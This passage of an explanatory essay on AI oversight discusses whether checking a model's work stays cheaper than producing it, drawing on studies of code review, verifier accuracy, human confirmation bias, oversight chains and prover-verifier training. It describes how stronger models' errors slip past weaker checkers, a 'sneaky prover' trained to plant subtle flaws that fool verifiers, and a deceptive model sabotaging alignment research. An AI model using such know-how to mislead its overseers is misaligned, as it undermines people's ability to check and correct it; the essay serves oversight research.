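Such disagreements can be settled for software. If Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody can follow her explanation, she can prove it exists by attacking the system. But the contest tests only deceptions that human programmers devised, and there is no similarly harmless way to test an argument about whether a future model will be safe.

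### Whether people can judge alignment research

Leike's plan depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce, and he warns that otherwise even a human researcher with a solution couldn't convince anyone. One reader of his proposal worried instead that people would be convinced too easily. Informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Another reader replied that good encryption systems, and attacks on them, are still easier to recognise than to invent.

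The reader who had raised the worry answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Before anyone could judge a design like AES, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack it would need to withstand. The reader guessed that creating AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good design. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

The two readers' views are compatible. Cryptographers who know the main attacks can check a new design against them with fairly little effort, but learning those attacks took a lot of work. Alignment research is much younger, and its evaluators may not yet know what to look for. A human researcher's proposal may also contain honest mistakes, whereas training can select a model's proposals for looking good to the evaluators.

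The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the problem in a talk at Anthropic in April 2025. His aim was to automate alignment research at the level of the best human experts, which would be a little like evaluating a colleague's work rather than a superintelligence's. He divided research according to how people can evaluate it:

- Some research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, and people can see whether the number went up.
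- Much research is ordinary science, in which people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory's predictions came true.
- Conceptual research offers an argument or a way of thinking that nobody can yet test by experiment or formal proof. People have to think about whether it is right.

Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second category and thinks it has advantages over biology or psychology, because researchers can run experiments quickly and change any part of the model they are studying. He worries more about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone. His examples include new threat models, research agendas and overall safety cases (arguments that a particular system is safe to develop or use).

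He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Researchers could insert deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and test whether an oversight method catches them. They could also have models predict the future of a simulated civilisation, then run the simulation to check the predictions. He thinks most of the work needed to automate conceptual research may be experimental.

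Testing evaluators with inserted errors is a good reply to the claim that conceptual research can't be evaluated at all. It is less reassuring about safety cases, which Carlsmith describes as, in a sense, the fundamental product that alignment research needs to deliver. The test shows whether evaluators can find kinds of mistakes that somebody already knows how to make, but not whether they would notice a consideration that everyone has missed.

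Carlsmith also doubts that breaking up the work and adding assistants can always make up for a lack of expertise. He imagines asking average online crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. They could divide the problem into parts and listen to debates, but he worries that they still wouldn't understand the research.

Carlsmith suggests that when people can't judge an output directly, they could judge the process that produced it. An investigator may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. People could train an AI model on problems they can check and study how well its behaviour carries over to harder ones. But this works only if the model isn't deliberately misleading them, so the overseer is again relying on the model's motives. A deceptive model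 might do good work elsewhere while sabotaging alignment research.

### Refrigerators and air conditioners

Wentworth thinks much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes from their different views on how easy it is to verify solutions. He expects that if he thoroughly researched something he had bought for his house, such as his refrigerator, desk or water bottle, he would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, since they won't know what to pay attention to.

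A formal proof wouldn't necessarily help. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a proof that a certain refrigerator best serves his long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them.

Christiano has written that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". People can recognise a good computer science paper that they couldn't have written, and they can test a graphics processor that they couldn't have built. He accepts that somebody could try to make hardware that only seems useful, but he thinks this would be much harder than making useful hardware, and that recognising an argument exposing the fake would be easier than designing the fake.

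Some of Christiano's supporters think Wentworth has misdescribed the disagreement. They claim that verification is easier than generation, which can be true even if both are hard. A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if noticing the faults would be harder than building a better refrigerator. Another commenter added that a buyer wants a product that improves her life and doesn't need the best possible one.

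These replies work well for refrigerators, where an undetected fault is usually a small loss. Wentworth answers that AI can be different, because if people's survival depends on a property of the system that is hard to verify, being able to verify everything else easily doesn't solve the problem. He gives strategic deception as a possible example. He still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect delegation to work as a rule.

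Wentworth and Christiano tried to test a small part of their disagreement on a portable air conditioner. Single-hose models blow indoor air outside, which draws warm air into the house. A second hose can avoid this. Wentworth thought buyers were overlooking a serious defect. Christiano predicted that a single-hose unit would be 25 to 30 percent less efficient when cooling a room from 90 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the second hose helped much less than either had predicted, by the measure Wentworth had chosen in advance. Wentworth then concluded that this measure had mostly failed to capture what he wanted to test. He trusted a later analysis more but warned readers to be suspicious of it, because he hadn't planned it beforehand.

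One appliance says almost nothing about how often verification fails, and a supporter of Christiano's view thought the episode had very little bearing on alignment anyway. The two sides still disagree about three factual questions:

1. How much of the work people want from strong models can those models produce in a form that has a short, reliable check?
2. When evaluators are skilled and have AI assistants, is it harder for a strong model to write a convincing wrong argument than a right one?
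3. How often does delegated work have serious faults that the people who asked for it can't detect, and do those faults include the ones that would make an AI system dangerous?

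## Does checking stay cheaper as models improve?

Since 2025 researchers have measured how well people and models can check the work of language models, which bears on the question much more directly than Wentworth and Christiano's air conditioner example. These measurements are easy to misread because "checking stays cheap" can mean several things. It can refer to the reviewer hours or computing power needed to check one answer. It can refer to whether the same checker still catches errors as the model producing the answers improves. It can also refer to how often a whole chain of oversight works, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. A check that takes one second may still miss most errors, so a result about time or computing power doesn't establish accuracy.

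Nobody had trained the models in these studies to make their outputs checkable. A poor result therefore shows how well an overseer can check work when developers do nothing about its presentation, and how much training would have to improve on that. It doesn't refute the case for checkable outputs, which is about models that have learned to present their work well. Most of the models also had no incentive to fool anyone, so a good result might not hold for a model that tries to.

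### The cost of one check

The claim that evaluation is easier than generation depends on how much effort each takes, and AI is reducing the effort of generation. If a model wrote one of Leike's 1,000-hour conference papers in ten hours and reviewers still needed 12, evaluating the paper would take longer than producing it, even though the reviewers' job hadn't changed. Faster production matters to an overseer mainly because it tends to mean more work to evaluate.

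Programmers already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

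| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled, so reviewers did not keep up by reading more carefully or faster. If the 89 percent human review rate also holds for early 2025, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but about nine times as many changes received no human review.

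Checking a single change didn't get easier either. He and his colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging and drew about 9 percent more human comments, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The time to merge includes waiting, so it is an inexact measure of the reviewers' effort.

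Much of the lost human review may have been unnecessary. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as evidence that quality held up, because these measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. The data come from a single firm with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers regard its gains in output as an upper bound.

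Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. But the difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people working with AI received no explicit review before they were closed.

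AI reviewers can take over some of the reading, but their comments need checking too. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. Interviews suggest that teams with too much to review turn to AI for help, but the results don't support the idea that AI review eliminates the extra volume.

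When the checker is a model, the cost is computing power. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried a very cheap check, in which a second model reads a finished answer once and writes nothing. An answer consists of T tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the second model assigns each token t a probability p_t given everything before it. The score is

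exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

The score would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. A high score means the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer, which may be a sign of an error.

Gorbett and Jana measured how often a check scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one; guessing would give 0.5. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the low-compute check reached 0.75, and having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers reached 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the low-compute check reached only 0.62, while solving the problem again reached 0.90. Solving it again can take ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and it requires a checker that can do the work itself, which an overseer of a stronger model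 doesn't have.

### A fixed checker and a stronger producer

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a checker keeps its accuracy as the producer improves. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models solved problems and judged solutions by all 15. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers kept eight of those attempts, half of them correct where possible. The checker saw the problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

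The strength of the producer mattered most for catching errors. In mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. The comparison used only problems that every producer sometimes got wrong, so the strong models' errors didn't simply come from a different set of problems.

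Weaker models often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution reads like a right one. The stronger models' wrong arguments were convincing because their remaining mistakes were subtler, which requires no intention to deceive.

The verifier accepted 32 percent of the weaker model's wrong solutions and 83 percent of the stronger model's. Even if it accepted every correct solution, passing the check would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by about 3.1 for the weaker model and only 1.2 for the stronger, so an overseer learns very little when the stronger model's solution passes.

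Verifiers accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, but the rate at which they rejected wrong ones showed no consistent trend. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging. When they wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, their own answer contained a mistake 39.1 percent of the time. Because these verifiers were partly solving the problems themselves, they lost some of the advantage that checking is meant to have over solving.

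Stronger models were usually better verifiers, but the size of the improvement depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and on hard problems in the other subjects it hardly rose at all. On easy problems, verifiers improved sharply once they could solve about 90 percent of them.

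Zhou and colleagues also measured how much checking improves answers by comparing the share that were correct before checking with the share that were correct among those GPT-4o accepted. The improvement was largest for weak-to-medium producers. On one group of 181 maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B before checking and 2.5 points behind after.

An example with partly invented numbers shows why the gains peak there. Take the false-acceptance rates from the mathematics result, 32 percent for weaker producers and 83 percent for a strong one, and suppose that:

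- A very weak model is right 5 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of its correct answers. About 12 percent of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 7 points.
- A middling model is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of its correct answers. About 74 percent of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 24 points.
- A strong model is right 90 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts all its correct answers. About 92 percent of accepted answers are correct, a gain of less than 2 points.

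The very weak model produces too few correct answers for the verifier to find. The strong model leaves less room for improvement, and the verifier accepts most of its errors. Its accepted answers are still the best of the three models', so a user who only wants good answers should prefer it. But nearly all of that quality comes from the model itself, so an overseer who relies on these answers is still trusting the model.

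Using a better checker didn't solve this. When the producer was strong, GPT-4o as a checker improved the results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither improved them by more than about 10 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found the same main trends with models trained to reason at length and with a 235-billion-parameter model. All of these models are well behind the best ones of 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. There is no reason in the study to expect the trend to reverse, but a reversal can't be ruled out.

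Gorbett and Jana's results might seem more encouraging, because their check often worked without a stronger checker. They measured how the check's accuracy correlated with the gap in ability between the checker and the model it checked. On MMLU, the correlation was +0.12 and not statistically significant. Two models of the same size from different families worked as well as a small model with a much stronger checker, apparently because different families make different mistakes. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words, the correlation was +0.63 (p = 0.03), so a stronger checker did help. On GSM8K, it was −0.22 and not significant.

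Gorbett and Jana's gap measures how much better the checker is than the producer, whereas a weak overseer has to check a producer stronger than itself. In every pair they tested, the checker was at least as accurate as the producer. Their closest case to a weaker checker is a pair with almost equal accuracy on TriviaQA, where the check scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Their results suggest that an overseer should choose a checker from a different model family, but don't show that a weak checker can keep up with a strong producer.

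### Facts, computations and matters of taste

The generation–verification gap may also depend on the kind of work. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, as when somebody can't remember a name but can pick it from a list.
- A computational gap is the kind in the guest-list puzzle, between finding a solution and testing one.
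- An aesthetic gap is the difference between writing like Shakespeare and recognising that Shakespeare is good. Nobody can measure it against an answer key.

Judging a contract or a research proposal is probably somewhat like judging prose. Zhou and colleagues used only benchmarks with answer keys, so they didn't test the kind of work that people most doubt is easy to check.

Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap because they could trace it to particular training data. They invented facts, such as a made-up medicine that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they asked each model to supply the answer and to judge proposed ones. The models learned to judge answers before they could supply them, and the gap closed in most models with further training. When they later trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability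 to supply the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

They also changed some of the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. An overseer who tested such a model by asking it questions would conclude that its knowledge was up to date, but the model would still accept the outdated answer when used as a verifier.

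Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models behave similarly, using facts from 2002 to 2024 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The web covers share prices most thoroughly and lottery numbers least. With little coverage, models from OpenAI and Google could neither supply nor judge the answers. With more coverage, they could judge answers better than they could supply them, and with still more they did both well. The models reached this last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, they were at the middle stage. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 supplied the right score about half the time, but it accepted 80 percent of correct proposed scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones.

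For facts, then, the gap seems to close as a model sees more data. Users are better off when it does, because the model can give them the answer. But the same model both produces and checks the answers here, so the result doesn't show whether a weak overseer can judge a stronger model's factual claims.

The comparison between large and small models is more relevant to that question. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues found that distillation widened the gap between judging and supplying, and that giving the models more time to reason did not close it. The smaller models kept more of their ability to accept correct statements than their ability to reject incorrect ones. A small trusted model may therefore stay fairly complete as a verifier while becoming less sound.

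### People who know less than the model

People can also accept too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers tested a model on the questions beforehand, it correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four.

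Participants were right 55 percent of the time by themselves and 71 percent after talking to the model. They spent about seven minutes on each question, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted the model's original answers without checking.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, or about 38 percent. In 20 of those 72, the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Judging by the overall accuracy, participants also rejected roughly 18 percent of the model's correct answers. Because three-quarters of the model's original answers were correct, these mistaken rejections cancelled out the corrections.

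Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. These participants corrected more of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, including the wrong ones.

In an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model did worse. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

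The participants were not experts, and the models date from 2023. An expert reviewer given a well-organised argument might do much better. The experiment still shows why success should be measured against two baselines: how well people do without a model's help, and how well they would do by accepting everything it gives them.

### Chains of overseers

If a fixed checker falls behind, developers could replace it as models improve. They might use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one and, if that succeeds, trust the stronger model to oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would work.

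They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a target that tries to get past it, and they use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the target's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. Each model has one rating for general ability, based on how people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for playing the overseer and the target. The researchers assume that a player's rating in a game stays flat until its general ability is high enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further ability makes no difference.

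Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games. One was a debate in front of a judge, and in the others the overseer had to spot or stop an opponent that was hiding something. In three of the four, including debate, extra general ability helped overseers more than targets, so the overseer would come out ahead if both sides improved by the same amount. The remaining game, in which the target hides a flaw in a program, favoured stronger targets. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at disguising it.

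A chain succeeds only if every link does. Suppose the final target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, both lines have a slope of 1, and there is no initial gap in the game. The first overseer and the final target then have equal game ratings, so a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time.

The assumption that they start level favours the overseer more than it may seem to. The target needs 400 more points of general ability just to draw level, so against a target of equal general ability the overseer would be 400 points ahead. With n equal steps, each target is 400/n points above its overseer in general ability, which leaves the overseer with a lead of 400 − 400/n points in the game. The whole chain succeeds with probability

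[1 / (1 + 10^(−(1 − 1/n)))]^n.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 350 | 88% | 37% |

Smaller steps make each link safer, but the lead can never exceed 400 points, so no link is more than about 91 percent safe. Each extra link also adds another chance to fail. Adding a second step helps, but adding more makes the chain worse.

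The result depends heavily on the overseer's head start. If models of equal general ability were also equal in the game, the first overseer would be 400 points behind the final target. A single step would then succeed only 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent, so dividing the gap would lower the success rate. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case.

Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted to the real games, and the best number of steps for each, to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability. They estimated 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while an overseer that plays the other games at random almost never wins. The estimated rates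 generally fall further as the gap widens.

The risk of failure also grows if developers have to repeat the process for later systems. A process that works 90 percent of the time has a more than 50 percent chance of failing at least once in seven independent uses.

These percentages are estimates from simple games, and the researchers tested only single steps. They calculated the results for chains by assuming the links are independent. In practice, a flaw that one overseer misses might make the next overseer worse at its job, or a later overseer might catch it. The targets tried to deceive only because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned deception through long training could be harder to catch.

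The model also gives a rough idea of how much training could help. A target that has learned to show its work clearly might be easier to oversee at the same level of general ability, which would increase the overseer's head start. In the worked example, another 100 points of head start would raise the success rate of a two-step chain from 58 to 72 percent. Engels and colleagues had no models trained this way, so their experiments can't show whether training would add those 100 points.

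## Can ease of checking be trained into a model?

Engels and colleagues could only calculate how much a bigger head start would help an overseer. Kirchner and colleagues tried to create one with checkability training. They used a large model from the GPT-4 family as the prover and much smaller models from the same family as verifiers, and tested them on grade-school maths problems. Their experiment started this line of research and still provides most of the evidence that training can make a model's work easier to check.

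### What training for correct answers does to a solution

Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same starting model for correct answers alone, as a comparison. A program compared each solution's final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write solutions that ended in the right answer, regardless of what came before it. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

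Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each whole solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them, but they were slower with the trained model's solutions and, OpenAI reports, made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to be able to check the answer.

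Later studies of other models found similar effects. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had three small commercial language models judge answers with and without explanations. Training after the initial text-prediction stage raised one open model's accuracy on grade-school maths by 56 percentage points, but its answers became hardly any easier to judge. One stage of that training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer that raters prefer, made errors harder to catch. Among wrong answers that the judges had accepted without an explanation, they caught 72 percent when shown explanations from before this stage and 60 percent when shown explanations from after it.

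Training a model for correctness alone can make its reasoning only slightly less legible. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, and the legibility score that another model gave its reasoning fell from about 93 to 91. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 open models by how well a weak model could finish a problem after seeing part of the stronger model's reasoning. More accurate models tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.39), but one of the most accurate came first.

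### The training game, round by round

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues added a verifier to the training. They started with a standard set of grade-school problems with known answers, added 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT had generated, and split them randomly into two halves. The verifier trained on one half and the prover on the other, so they never trained on the same problem. Each round then went as follows:

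1. A fresh copy of the small model learns to score solutions. Its training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it can't do well by accepting everything. In the opening round, all the solutions come from the starting prover.
2. A fresh copy of the large model learns to write solutions that score well. For each problem, its instructions randomly assign it the helpful role or the sneaky role. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
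3. The researchers put some of the new solutions into the verifier's training data and begin the next round.

Both models restart from their original state each time, so only the training data carry over.

The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. Let V(x, z) be the score it gives to solution z of problem x. For a right solution z₁ and a wrong solution z₂, training minimises

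−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters here, so the verifier could add 1,000 to both without changing the loss. To keep scores near zero, Kirchner and colleagues add a small penalty, λV(x, z)², for each solution. They found that an ordinary loss for classifying solutions as right or wrong worked about as well.

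### Why the choice of reward mattered

A solution has to fit the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tried different ways to combine these requirements.

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of that group. The reward is

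- V′ if the solution scores above average and fits the role,
- −V′ if it scores above average and doesn't fit the role,
- −1 if it doesn't score above average.

This is called the signed relative convincingness reward. An alternative, the correctness-gated reward, gives a solution the verifier's score if it fits the role and a fixed −2 if it doesn't. The table shows both rewards for four invented solutions, assuming each role wrote all four.

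| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Relative reward: helpful / sneaky | Gated reward: helpful / sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 3 | 2 | 2 / −2 | 3 / −2 |
| B, wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 / 0.5 | −2 / 1.5 |
| C, right | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 / −1 | 0.5 / −2 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 / −1 | −2 / −1 |

The relative reward gives the helpful prover less for C, which is right but unconvincing, than for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put being convincing first. The gated reward puts fitting the role first, which seems more natural, but training with it went worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to learn to be convincing. The number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3, when it should have risen, and began to rise only from round 5.

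Their explanation is that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles. Suppose the sneaky prover always wrote in bullet points. The verifier could then get good results by rejecting any solution in bullet points, without learning anything about mathematics, and the next sneaky prover could fool it by writing in paragraphs.

To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess which role had produced a solution. Under the relative reward, the classifier was almost always right by the end of the first round but was close to chance throughout the last one. Under the gated reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart. This fits the explanation, but they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward, and they didn't test its solutions on people.

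The researchers also tried a reward based only on the verifier's score, with no roles. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. Making a verifier harder to fool doesn't necessarily make solutions easier for people to check.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The verifier commits to a scoring rule, with scores between 0 and 1, knowing that the provers will then respond to it as well as they can. In a verifier-leading equilibrium, neither the verifier nor the provers can gain by changing strategy.

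The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. It also assumes that a prover always gets more reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher score brings more reward. Under these assumptions, a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness exactly when they form a verifier-leading equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

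One direction of the proof is simple. If the pair is complete and sound, neither the verifier nor either prover can gain by changing strategy, because the verifier makes no mistakes, the helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward, and every wrong solution earns the sneaky prover the same reward.

For the other direction, suppose the players are in equilibrium. The verifier moves first and could get zero loss by being perfect, so its loss must be zero. It must also be sound, because if any wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by submitting it. The helpful prover must always be right, because it would gain by replacing any wrong solution with a right one. The verifier must fully accept the helpful prover's solutions, because otherwise the verifier's loss would be above zero.

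Real language models break these assumptions. They choose their words partly at random, and they can't produce every possible assignment of solutions to problems. At best, we can expect training to find an approximate equilibrium, and even that isn't guaranteed. The relative reward also breaks an assumption, because it gives B more than C in the helpful role even though only C fits.

The theorem also doesn't require the verifier to be weak. A verifier that solved every problem itself and compared answers would satisfy it. The proof assumes that some available verifier makes no mistakes, which is in doubt when the verifier is much less capable than the prover.

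### Harder to fool, and fooled by subtler errors

In the early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. This took more training steps in each later round. The verifiers might have been improving, or training in one role might have interfered with the other, since both provers were a single model with different instructions.

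Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate models only to fool the verifiers, using either the relative reward, the gated reward or the verifier's score alone. These attacks also needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none of them fooled verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size were weaker, and two of the three kinds of attack could still fool them until round 4.

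These results show that the verifiers became harder to fool, but another attack or a longer run might still succeed. Kirchner and colleagues didn't try attacks that use access to the verifier's internal workings, for example.

The wrong solutions that did fool the verifiers became subtler. One from the first round answers a problem in which John takes three exams lasting three hours in total, the first 45 minutes long and the second 90. The sneaky prover makes three errors, adding 45 and 90 to get 110, converting three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracting 110 from 150 to get 33.

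In one problem from round 3, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 2.875, so they need three gallons, or $75 each. The sneaky prover gets 3.25 instead, buys four gallons and charges them $100 each. The rest of its solution is correct. Some late errors were still crude, though, and another solution from round 3 gives the length of November as 11 days.

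Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low, as expected if a single bad step remained in otherwise sound work.

### What people could check

For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from contractors, who again had 45 seconds per solution. They excluded four of the 75 contractors for doing no better than chance. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from every stage of training, in random order. Contractors worked for at most four hours and never learned which of their judgments were correct.

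Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct substantially more often, but the gain in accuracy was only about half that from training for correctness alone.

The helpful prover therefore recovered its starting legibility but didn't exceed it. The starting model already wrote legibly because the researchers had trained it on human-written derivations. The experiment shows that a model can become more accurate without the loss of legibility that training for correctness alone caused, which supports the case for training over testing. But it doesn't show that training can make a model's work clearer than the human writing it learned from. That limit matters most for methods that no human has written up.

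Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. If someone found one, checkability training might lose some of its advantage over correctness-only training.

The wrong solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues tested people on deliberately misleading solutions only in an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. The contractors became less accurate as the sneaky prover improved. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. They could have improved with practice or worsened with fatigue, so the decline might have had nothing to do with the solutions.

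If the decline was real, it suggests that small models and people share some blind spots, which is a reason to use small models in place of people during training. But the verifier got new training after every round and the people didn't. Someone reading a solution without the verifier's help would be better off with a helpful model and worse off with a sneaky one, and she might not know which she had. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that criticise other models' work, which could give her some help.

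The contractors could probably have solved the problems themselves with more time. The 45-second limit stands in for the gap between an overseer and a more capable model, but it may be a poor substitute, because clear presentation may help a person who is short of time much more than one facing mathematics beyond their understanding.

### How weak the verifier can be

Checkability training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's. Outside that range, it failed in different ways.

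| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training followed much the same course throughout this range |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool |

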